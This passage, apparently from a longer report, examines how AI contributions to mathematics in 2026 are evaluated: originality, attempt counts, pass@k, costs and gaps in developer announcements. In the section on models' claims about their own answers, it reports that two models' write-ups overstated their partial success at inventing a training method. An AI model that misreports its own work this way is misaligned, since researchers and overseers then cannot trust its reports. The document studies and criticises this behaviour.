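In July 2026 Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI contributions had so far consisted of applying known techniques. Bloom compared what mathematicians know to a spiky shape with many gaps between the spikes. He wrote that AI had proved very good at filling the gaps, and that the open question was whether it could push the outer boundary. Filling a gap can still change a field. The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, for example, brought deep results from number theory into combinatorics.

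The October results gave this view some of its best evidence. The 3SUM algorithm modifies Coppersmith's 1982 matrix method, which uses an identity that Schönhage published in 1981. Another example is the 199-page paper, which proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2. The paper shows that none has a real part above 7/8. Previously, nobody could rule out zeros from a strip of any fixed width. The paper contains a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality, with a question mark.

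Mathematicians considered the 7/8 bound for the zeta function important. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a very strong intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without the full Riemann hypothesis. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Alex Kontorovich said of OpenAI's work, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". Six weeks later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made the bound obsolete. The paper's lasting value now depends largely on its method and its results for related functions.

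The strongest evidence on the other side is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as solving them exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent many years trying to prove it, read the paper the night it was released. In messages published by her husband, Aaronson, she wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code is a way of writing information redundantly so that a quick test can detect errors, and proofs in this area depend on having the right one. Moshkovitz said this was neither of the two codes that specialists would have expected.

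Her judgement deserves a lot of weight, because few people know the alternatives as well and she had no reason to overpraise the work of a machine that had beaten her to the proof. But it was her first impression of a paper she found almost impossible to read without AI help. She also suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist. If it does, mathematicians might have no further use for the new code.

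Those who think the dispute matters little argue that human mathematicians mostly reuse techniques too. Roman Sauer repeats an old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. One of his own tricks is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He found this trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He called both solutions deeply creative.

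The reply is convincing on whether a result is an advance. Nobody would reject a human's proof of a faster 3SUM algorithm because its main identity dates from 1981, and the same standard should apply to Claude. The reply is less convincing on Bloom's question of what AI may do next. A system that only recombines known techniques might fail on problems that need a new theory, even if it solves hundreds of others. The Unique Games proof makes it doubtful that current systems have this limit, but the evidence is limited because the proof contributed a new code rather than a new theory.

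Early verdicts on originality are also biased. Sauer recognised his own trick within a day, but to establish that an idea is new, experts have to understand it and rule out earlier versions, which can take months. The first reports on a large release will therefore tend to find more old techniques than new ones. If a paper is badly written, though, an old idea in unfamiliar notation may at first look new.

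## Single attempts, repeated attempts and guided conversations

A proof is valid however many failed attempts came before it, but a single success is weak evidence of a model's ability because it may be typical or may be one lucky run in a hundred. On Will Brian's hypergraph problem, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in one run out of four and GPT-5.4 in two, which is too few runs to show that either is better. An assessor needs to know how many attempts there were and what each one included.

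### What one attempt includes

An attempt can be a single prompt and reply with a chat model, or it can be days of work by an agent. FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 open conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom gave to five models. The agent in each attempt can run programs, store notes, keep a to-do list and hand parts of the work to subagents, which are copies of the model with their own instructions. It has Lean, computer algebra software and an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access. The attempt ends when Comparator accepts a proof or disproof, or when the agent has used up $300 or 72 hours of working time.

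An attempt like this can contain dozens of abandoned proofs, and an agent that gives the same question to ten subagents has in effect tried ten times. So the number of attempts means little unless readers also know the budget for each.

The number of prompts is no better as a measure. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single agent had produced almost all of its 372 October results from a single prompt. This means that nobody steered the model along the way, but somebody could still have sent the same prompt several times and kept the best answer. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000.

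### Four ways to run a model

| Design | Who responds to the model's output | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Nobody | The model can do it alone, at an unknown rate |
| Independent repeats | Nobody, and each run starts afresh | Roughly how often the model can do it |
| Automatic continuation | A program | The model and the program can do it together without a person |
| Steering | A person | The model can do it with that person's help |

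Repeats are most useful when a verifier can pick out the successes. The October round of First Proof had no such verifier, because the proofs were in ordinary prose. GPT-6 Astra's seven correct answers there cost $36, and the nine from ProofCouncil, a harness that uses the same model, cost $1,888. That would have paid for 52 rounds of direct queries, one of which might well have solved the two extra questions. But somebody would then have had to find the correct proof among 52 candidates, and part of the harness's value is that it makes this choice itself. With only one run of each system on ten questions, the difference of two could also be luck.

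Automatic continuation covers a wide range of set-ups, from the three passes of OpenConjecture to sampling methods that put earlier programs in the next prompt. Another evaluator can rerun the code for any of these set-ups, but would find it much harder to repeat a conversation guided by a person.

A person guiding a model can also give away information unintentionally. When Guruswami and Gopalan objected to GPT-5's first argument about clique-avoiding codes, they also told it that its answer was false. In *Accelerating mathematical research with language models*, a case study of one lemma in convex analysis, GPT-5 Pro suggested useful directions and proved some intermediate results, but it needed close supervision to correct subtle mistakes. The supervision does not make the lemma any weaker, but the case is not evidence that the model could have proved it alone.

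### Sixty-eight conjectures, one attempt each

Bloom had criticised the use of his website's problems as a benchmark because they differ so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them. For FrontierMath Erdős, he went through the 652 open problems and chose those he thought most difficult and interesting. He included a problem only if a human's solution to it would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August.

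He also chose the problems so that solving one would not immediately solve another, with one exception. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours the plane needs if no two points exactly 1 apart may share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. Each task has to be a statement to prove or disprove, so the problem appears as three conjectures, one for each number, and a proof of any one would disprove the other two. Seven other problems concern Sidon sets, so a single new idea might solve several of them.

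Fifty of the Lean statements came from Google DeepMind's library. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

Each model then had one attempt at each conjecture. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved Problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved Problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, did not solve any of the conjectures.

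These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can have the right idea but reach its spending limit while writing it in Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is 18 pages long in prose but 1.2 million lines long in Lean, mainly because it needs a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library.

### The budget error

OpenAI had not published prices for GPT-6 Astra when the run took place, so Epoch AI's software calculated its cost using the prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high. Attempts that stopped at a recorded $300 had cost between $545 and $572.

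Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost from the token counts and accepted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices. The correction removed one success, a disproof of Problem 1 that cost $405. The failures could stay as they were, since an attempt that failed with $550 would presumably have failed with $300 too.

Any effect on the agent's decisions can't be corrected afterwards. The agent has a tool that shows how much money is left, and when it had really spent $300, the tool showed about $140 remaining. An agent that knew it was almost out of money might have dropped an expensive approach or started writing up sooner. Adamczewski and Bloom mention this problem and decided that accepting it was better than discarding the run.

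### Repeating the attempts

Epoch AI then ran the same version of GPT-6 Astra on the problems again, often with a larger budget and sometimes with a different agent set-up. The table includes the attempts from the first run.

| Problem | Conjecture | Outcome | Successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Some graphs need infinitely many colours even though every finite part is very close to two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
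| 126 | The sums of pairs from n numbers have many more than log n different prime factors between them | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, the largest number is at least a fixed multiple of 2ⁿ | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 548 | A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to (but not including) 2 is the growth exponent for graphs that avoid some bipartite graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
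| 56 others | Various | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

The other seven conjectures had no completed repeats. Epoch AI excludes the extra attempts from the benchmark score because the budgets, set-up and number of tries varied. The extra attempts are still the best available evidence on how far a single attempt can be trusted.

Repeated attempts strengthen the comparison between models. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none, which was weak evidence of a difference. If two successes fell at random among the two models' 136 attempts, both would go to GPT-6 Astra about one time in four. Luck became a poor explanation when GPT-6 Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 again in all eight further attempts, since the four other models had failed in all eight of theirs.

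The repeats also suggest that the score of 3% is more stable than a count of two would normally be. All ten solutions to Problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, while every solution to the other three problems cost at least that much, so the repeats would have added no new problems under a strict $300 limit. Spending more per attempt seems to have mattered at least as much as making more attempts, although the experiment was not designed to separate the two.

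Repeated attempts at the same problem sometimes produced different arguments. Bloom's first impression is that the six disproofs of Problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the two disproofs of Problem 1 are essentially the same. For Problem 126, Erdős and Turán had shown that the number of primes is at least a constant times log n. GPT-6 Astra found three different proofs that improve this bound to a constant times a power of n, with exponents 1/8, 1/3 and 1/2. The bound with exponent 1/2 is much the strongest, but all three proofs count equally in pass-or-fail scoring.

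By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in OpenAI's October release. None of the models Epoch AI had evaluated by then had a published training cutoff after June, so none could have been trained on the solutions. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out the conjectures solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

### Estimating pass@k

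The usual summary of repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If c of n attempts succeeded, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only failures.

For Problem 1, n = 4 and c = 2. The estimate for one attempt is 1 − 2/4 = 1/2. Four attempts form six pairs, and only one pair consists of the two failures, so the estimate for two attempts is 1 − 1/6 = 5/6.

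Squaring the observed failure rate underestimates, on average, the chance of at least one success in two attempts. Here the observed failure rate is 1/2, so that method would give 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. To see the bias, suppose the true success rate is 1/2, so that the true chance of at least one success in two attempts is 3/4, and many evaluators each make four attempts. They will see 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 successes with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The standard formula gives them estimates of 0, 1/2, 5/6, 1 and 1, which average exactly 3/4 when weighted by those probabilities. Squaring the failure rate gives an average of 11/16.

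The formula is correct only on average, and with few attempts a single estimate can be far off. For three attempts at Problem 1 it gives 1, because there were only two failures in total and any three attempts therefore include a success. The formula also assumes that every attempt had the same settings. Epoch AI's repeats did not, so the figure of 5/6 combines attempts with different budgets.

A model can get the same score in two runs while solving partly different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of the older GPT-5 Pro on 48 hard problems with known answers. The model solved six in each run, but only four were the same, so it solved eight different problems across the two.

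Additional runs eventually stop helping. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5's pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k runs, appeared to level off below 50% over 32 runs. Including runs of other models raised the share to 57%. Epoch AI guessed that these models would solve less than 70% even with unlimited runs. Newer models later scored 90% on the benchmark's hardest tier, which the older models probably could not have reached with any number of runs.

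### What a few failures can prove

If a model's true success rate on a problem is p, the chance that three attempts all fail is (1 − p)³. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.63, so three failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 63%.

| Failures, with no success | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

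Most benchmark results on open problems belong in the top row. A single failure by Claude Fable 5 on a conjecture is almost no evidence about that conjecture, although 68 failures together are substantial evidence about the model. Success rates estimated from a few attempts are just as uncertain. One success in three attempts, as for Problems 548 and 571, gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 91%, and six successes in six attempts show only that the rate is probably above 61%.

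The repeated attempts are more informative when pooled across problems. Excluding Problems 1, 74 and 126, Epoch AI tried 58 problems more than once, for a total of 178 attempts, and two (about 1%) succeeded. GPT-6 Astra therefore had little chance of solving a typical problem on the list at these budgets. A few of the 56 unsolved problems could still have had success rates of a third or more, but nobody can tell which.

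### The price of a solution

Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on a fixed run that cost about $20,000 and solved two problems. The $20,000 must be what the run would have cost if every failed attempt had stopped at $300. Because of the metering error, those attempts ran to about $550, so the actual cost was probably nearer $37,000.

All attempts cost over $220,000 and solved five problems, an average of more than $44,000 per solved problem. This average rose partly because the easiest problems came first and because Problem 74, which was solved six times, counts only once. The later attempts also had larger budgets.

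Both figures are far above the cost of the runs that succeeded. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or about 2% of the money spent on all attempts. A developer who reported only the successes could accurately say that a model had disproved one of Erdős's oldest conjectures for $405, but readers would badly underestimate the cost of getting such a result.

### The black-hole symmetries

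When a person steers, it is tempting to credit the success to whatever they did just before it. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI and Vanderbilt University, describes such a case in the collection by Bubeck and colleagues. It concerns an equation for waves around a rotating black hole that do not change with time or with the angle around its axis:

∂ᵣ(Δ ∂ᵣψ) + ∂ₓ((1 − x²) ∂ₓψ) = 0, with Δ = r² − 2Mr + a².

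Here r is a radial coordinate, x is the cosine of the angle from the axis, M is the black hole's mass and a measures its spin. A symmetry of the equation is a transformation that turns every solution into another solution. Lupsasca had recently found three non-obvious symmetries, which help explain why another body's tidal pull does not deform a black hole. The model had no access to his paper.

He asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries. After 5 minutes and 13 seconds, it wrongly answered that there were none beyond trivial scalings. He then started a new session and asked first about the same equation in flat space, without the black hole. The model found the right answer in 10 minutes and 27 seconds. When he repeated the original question in that session, it found all three symmetries in 18 minutes and 9 seconds.

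Lupsasca concludes that the warm-up mattered, and there is a good mathematical reason to think so, because the two equations are the same equation in different coordinates. Setting ρ = √(Δ(1 − x²)) and z = (r − M)x turns the black-hole equation into the flat one, where ρ is the distance from the axis and z is the position along it. Once the model had the flat symmetries, it only had to find this change of coordinates and translate them. If the warm-up helped, it did so by supplying most of the answer, and whoever chose it had to know that the two problems shared a structure.

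But the experiment doesn't establish that the warm-up helped. The second session was also a fresh attempt, and the model reasoned more than three times as long on the black-hole question. One failure is compatible with almost any success rate for the direct question. If the direct question works half the time and the warm-up does nothing, a failure followed by a success would still happen one time in four. Chance could determine whether a given run starts with a productive approach, even though Lupsasca is surely right that the formulas are too structured to be a lucky guess.

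The missing control is to ask the direct question several more times, each in a new session. If three direct attempts all failed and three attempts with the warm-up all succeeded, the probability of a split this clean would be 1 in 20 under the assumption that the warm-up had no effect. That test needed only four more runs, or a little over an hour of the model's time at the speeds he reports. Trying an unrelated warm-up of similar length would help test whether the flat-space problem itself helped or whether any long conversation would have.

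### Claude's cycles

In *Claude's Cycles* (2026), the computer scientist Donald Knuth gives an unusually full account of a steered run on a problem he had worked on for several weeks. The problem concerns an m × m × m grid of points whose opposite faces are joined, so that a step off one side comes back on the other. From each point ijk, three moves are possible, which increase i, j or k by 1. The task is to find a rule that works for every m above 2 and divides all 3m³ moves into three closed tours, each visiting every point exactly once.

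Knuth had solved the case m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for m from 4 to 16. Stappers then gave the question to Claude Opus 4.6 in Knuth's exact words and told it to record its progress in a file after every program it ran. About an hour later, on its 31st exploration, the model found a rule that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers tested the rule for every odd m up to 101, and Knuth proved that it works for all odd m. Kim Morrison soon formalised that proof in Lean.

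The proof works only for odd m. In one stretch of the first tour, i stays at 0 and k rises by 2 at each return to the points where i + j + k is a multiple of m. Steps of 2 around a ring of m positions reach every position only if m is odd.

Stappers's part in the odd case was mostly clerical. He restarted the session when random errors stopped it, which lost some earlier results, and he had to remind the model to update its notes after every two or three programs. Knuth reports no mathematical hint at this stage. A simple program could have sent the same reminders, so this run is closer to automatic continuation than the many human interventions suggest. People contributed the question, strong evidence that it had an answer, the wider testing and the proof.

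Claude's rule was also one of many that would have worked. Knuth counted 760 rules of the same general type that work for all odd m, and one in six of the 4,554 solutions for m = 3 extends to such a rule. This suggests that another run might also have succeeded, perhaps with a different rule, but nobody reports running the same prompt again from the start.

For even m, the search got stuck, although the person and the model were the same. By the end, Claude could no longer write and run its own programs correctly. Another session of about four hours made some progress after Stappers gave a technical hint, suggesting a particular optimisation tool, but it produced no general rule. On 4 March Ho Boon Suan reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had written a program that handled every even m he tried from 8 to 2,000. GPT-5.4 Pro then wrote a 14-page paper proving that the program always works, and Ho did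 not have to edit it.

In the prompt for the proof, Ho named the program and linked to Knuth's note. The run counts as single-shot because it used one prompt, but it began with a complete construction and a published proof of the odd case to imitate. Keston Aquino-Michaels, working with GPT and Claude, found a much simpler rule for even m and checked it by computer for m up to 2,000. The rule still lacked a general proof. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a paper on a multi-agent system for long research tasks, takes up that proof and has the agents build it as a document they can keep revising.

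The people involved in these later successes knew that the odd case had a neat answer and could read how Claude had found it, so the successes are not repeats of Stappers's run. *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* (2026) comes closer to an independent check on the problem's difficulty, because it was already in preparation when Knuth's note appeared and proves the result for every m ≥ 3 by a different construction.

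### What a rerun needs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so even a perfect rerun will not reproduce the same text. What it can reproduce is the success rate, and for that an evaluator has to keep more than the final proof:

- The exact model version. Epoch AI published the code for FrontierMath Erdős, but it tested a pre-release GPT-6 Astra, and the version on sale may behave differently.
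- The full transcript, including failed sessions and restarts. Lupsasca published his conversation. For OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs.
- The settings, such as how much reasoning the model may do, and the instructions that the harness adds to the prompt.
- The tools and sources available to the model. A rerun with web search is a different experiment once the solution is online.
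- The budget, in tokens as well as money. Epoch AI could repair its pricing mistake only because it had the token counts.
- The rule for stopping, both within an attempt and between attempts.

Evaluators can easily overlook how their rule for when to stop affects the reported success rate. Suppose a model's true success rate is 1/2, and an evaluator repeats the prompt until the model succeeds, then reports one success out of the total number of attempts. Half the time, the report will be one out of one. The reported rate will average 69%, even though the evaluator has recorded every attempt honestly. Fixing the number of attempts in advance removes this bias.

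Repeated attempts are also best made before anyone publishes the solution. Lupsasca's symmetries are now published, along with a conversation that leads to them, so a newer model that answers the direct question correctly may have been trained on either.

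## What announcements by developers leave out

Lupsasca reported both the session in which GPT-5 Pro missed the black-hole symmetries and the one in which it found them. Developers usually announce only the successes. Readers then have to rely on the model's claim that its answer is correct and the developer's claim about what the model achieved.

### Models' claims about their own answers

In the study of 700 Erdős problems by Feng and colleagues, people could conclusively grade 200 of the answers that Aletheia's own verifier had passed, and 137 of those (68.5%) were wrong.

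That was in December 2025. In First Proof's October 2026 round, GPT-6 Astra answered all ten questions, even though wrong answers lost points, and got three wrong. The two sets of problems are too different to show how much models have improved, but three failures in ten are too many for anyone to accept a model's proof without checking it.

A model's write-up can also overstate a partial success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models' write-ups overstated the results.

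A second model's approval is also weak evidence. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a number theory paper in which Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no mistake in twelve rounds of review. A checking agent called OSVerify then found one. This comparison is also self-reported, by the team that built OSVerify.

### Tao's list

In his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Tao rewrote the claim that AI can do mathematics as a template with blanks: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks with some success rate. People who argue about AI's abilities often fill in the blanks differently. An announcement that a problem has been solved identifies the task, but it can leave out the expense, the supervision and the success rate.

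Tao finds that most of the public evidence has this fault, and Adamczewski and Bloom arrange his complaints into four shortcomings and add a fifth:

1. Developers announce successes and not failures.
2. They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost.
3. Nobody outside knows how much human mathematicians guided the model.
4. It is unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature.
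5. Different models rarely get the same problems under the same conditions, so the results can't rank them or date a new ability.

A fixed test with published conditions addresses all of these omissions except overlap with the literature. First Proof's first round, in February 2026, was a partial step towards such a test, although developers ran their own models. OpenAI disclosed that its model was still in training at the time. It also said that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, asked for clearer proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts.

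OpenAI published attempts at all ten questions, so its failures were visible. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five of the attempts were likely to be correct, but experts had rejected one it had earlier been confident in.

### Ten successes out of how many?

Suppose a developer announces ten solved problems. The table compares two ways this could have happened, assuming one attempt per problem and a cost of $300 per attempt. The last row also assumes that checkers accept one in every 200 wrong proofs.

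| | 20 problems tried | 2,000 problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 0.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 27% to 73% | 0.24% to 0.92% |
| Cost per success | $600 | $60,000 |
| Wrong proofs expected to pass the check | at most 0.1 | about 10 |

A mathematician with a similar problem has good reason to try the model in the first history, but in the second it will probably fail. In the last row, a model that solved nothing in 2,000 attempts could still produce about ten apparent successes, even with a check that is 99.5% reliable. The number of problems tried therefore affects how much readers should trust the proofs themselves, unless the check is close to perfect.

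OpenAI's 1 August 2026 announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, called the results "a selection of ten" but did not say how many problems the model had tried. It put the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Read literally, that figure excludes failed attempts, which accounted for about 98% of the spending in FrontierMath Erdős. Wrong proofs like those in the table are less of a worry here because all ten results came with Lean certificates.

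The certificates could not show what was new. OpenAI had said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results relied on more recent ideas without citing them properly. One was a better limit on how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that the mathematician Stephen Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, and Miller accused OpenAI of plagiarism.

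The other result, in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, but he criticized the company for ignoring them in its publicity. OpenAI later corrected its wording.

### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly 1 apart among n points in the plane. In a square grid with spacing 1, a point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. A finer grid with spacing 1/√65 gives more pairs. Two of its points are 1 apart when the squares of the numbers of grid steps across and up between them add up to 65. Since 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4², and each sum allows eight directions, a point away from the edge has 16 neighbours at distance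 1, which gives about 8n pairs.

The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways because its prime factors, 5 and 13, split further in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole and i is the square root of −1. Here 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 can give 4 + 7i or 8 − i, which correspond to the sums 4² + 7² and 8² + 1². More primes give more choices, and Erdős used this to reach about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards 0 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above a fixed positive number.

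OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems whose richer symmetries allow many more choices. This gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, with a fixed δ above 0 (OpenAI, 2026). Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The best upper bound on the exponent, from 1984, is 4/3, so Sawin's value closes about 4% of the gap. As with the 3SUM exponent, any fixed improvement was enough to refute the conjecture.

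The checking was thorough. Nine mathematicians from outside the company verified the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it. The announcement tells readers far less about how the model found the proof:

- **Selection.** OpenAI had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems". It did not give the size of the collection or say what happened to the others.
- **Attempts and cost.** It gave neither for the original run. After verifying the proof, it measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing, and published a chart. That helps to answer whether they could do it again, but OpenAI ran the test on this problem because a model had already solved it.
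- **Human guidance.** OpenAI said the model worked autonomously and was not trained or set up for this problem. It released a shortened version of the model's reasoning, but the announcement contains no prompt.
- **Earlier work.** OpenAI said openly that number theorists already knew the main tools.

OpenAI did not name the model either, and this has already caused confusion. In He's table, the result is credited to GPT-5.4, which was already public, but OpenAI describes an internal model. A reader of the table could conclude that any subscriber might have found the proof.

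Nobody appears to have published a reproduction with a model that was publicly available at the time. The closest is Anthropic's report, days later, that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. If so, the ability was not unique to OpenAI's model, but the claim of independence also comes from a developer. A rerun today would be hard to interpret, because the knowledge that the conjecture is false would be enough to steer a model toward a disproof.

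### The release of 6 October 2026

For the October release, OpenAI did disclose how many problems it attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems. The 722 papers cover 372 of these, or 9.3%. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions amount to about 5.9% of the 4,000 problems.

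The meaning of these rates depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues call them major open problems, a term that covers a wide range of difficulty. They contrast the result with a 45% rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They also count 90 of the solved problems in an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, so the model solved at least 18% of the problems it tried from that list, about twice its overall rate. That is odd if the most important problems are also the hardest. OpenAI may have spent more on them, since it said that the 7/8 bound for the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure.

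The same uncertainty affects the cost. Leech and colleagues estimate an average of $100 to $1,000 per result. If failures cost as much as successes, the true cost per result was nearly eleven times as high, roughly $1,100 to $11,000.

Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of 719 manuscripts, or 42%. A problem can have several manuscripts, so the share of the 372 problems with a Lean proof may not be 42%. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

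In files published with the papers, OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Within a day, it withdrew three papers. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used the same construction (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). OpenAI recorded the withdrawals in a public log and soon repaired 14 more papers. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal for research at this level.

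Other results have similar dependencies. The 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. An assessor has to check all three papers before accepting the proof.

Only three of the 722 papers had been withdrawn, but most had received little scrutiny by then, so the low count is weak evidence that the rest are correct. The makers of OSVerify have since reported mistakes in 11 of the preprints. These are selected results, so they don't give an error rate for the release, and many mistakes in proofs can be repaired. In November, He said the results range from work worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, to claims that are "simply wrong".

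Novelty is harder to assess than correctness. The most systematic attempt so far is Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which used AI to read the papers on 38 of the more prominent problems and compare their methods with the literature. The review found some techniques that appear to be new, many new combinations of known ones, and cases of "rediscovery without citation". Xie calls these judgements provisional, and the literature searches were incomplete. Some duplication of earlier work is likely, but nobody has a reliable count.

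Outsiders cannot rerun the model. Only ten results come with published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning. OpenAI helped set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians and followed its advice on how to publish, but declined its request to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. The company replied that such tests help it develop tools for mathematics and science.

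Cost can also keep others from repeating a result. OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations took a swarm of models three and a half days, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* puts the cost of the computing at millions of dollars. Few mathematics departments could afford that, even with access to the model.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's disclosures vary by result. The announcement that included the Hadamard matrix of order 668 was unusually complete. Alpöge and two colleagues, working with Claude, presented matrices for all twelve orders below 2,000 for which none was known, so no failures in that range can be missing. The Jacobian counterexample needed little disclosure because it is an explicit formula, and other people verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day.

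Anthropic has sometimes disclosed more about cost and prompts than OpenAI did in May. For two cryptography results from July, it gave a token cost of $100,000 and a prompt, as Willison (2026) reports on his blog. The published account of the 3SUM algorithm gives the length of the session and the task that led to it. Developers rarely publish unsuccessful attempts at famous problems, but in August Anthropic published Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, three months before the proof. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) lists the attempt among that summer's AI results.

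Other releases omit more. Alpöge released only a short explanatory note with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On the same day, he and the mathematician T. Buckmaster posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations even with no outside force. When *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* appeared later that month, they had not released the numerical part, which anyone checking the whole argument would need. OpenAI disclosed more about the number of problems tried, which the notes give for its October release but not for any of Anthropic's results.

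### Does a correct proof need a denominator?

Developers can reply that these omissions don't affect the mathematics. Journals don't ask authors how many other problems they failed to solve, and the unit distance conjecture would be just as false if the disproof had been the only success in 10,000 runs. One success is also enough to show that AI can do such work. Epoch AI agrees and calls the unit distance result and others like it "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research.

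An announcement that a model has proved a theorem can leave out the success rate if the theorem has passed a reliable check. If the check is weak, the number of attempts matters. If the developer claims that the model can prove the theorem alone, readers also need the prompts and a record of any human help.

Tao considers even a verified proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, and suggests that authors should publish only results on which they could give a clear, expert-level talk. This is a standard for what counts as a contribution to mathematics, since a formally verified theorem is true whether or not anyone can explain it.

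A published proof doesn't show how reliable a model is, what it would cost to use on another problem, or whether it is better than other models. OpenAI and Anthropic reported disproofs of the unit distance conjecture within days of each other, but the proofs don't show whether one model needed two attempts and the other a thousand.

Developers also tend to draw conclusions that go beyond the theorem. In its May announcement, OpenAI argued that the abilities behind the proof would be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine. A biologist deciding whether to rely on the model would need to know how often it is wrong, which a single success doesn't show.

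### Paid access to the verifiers

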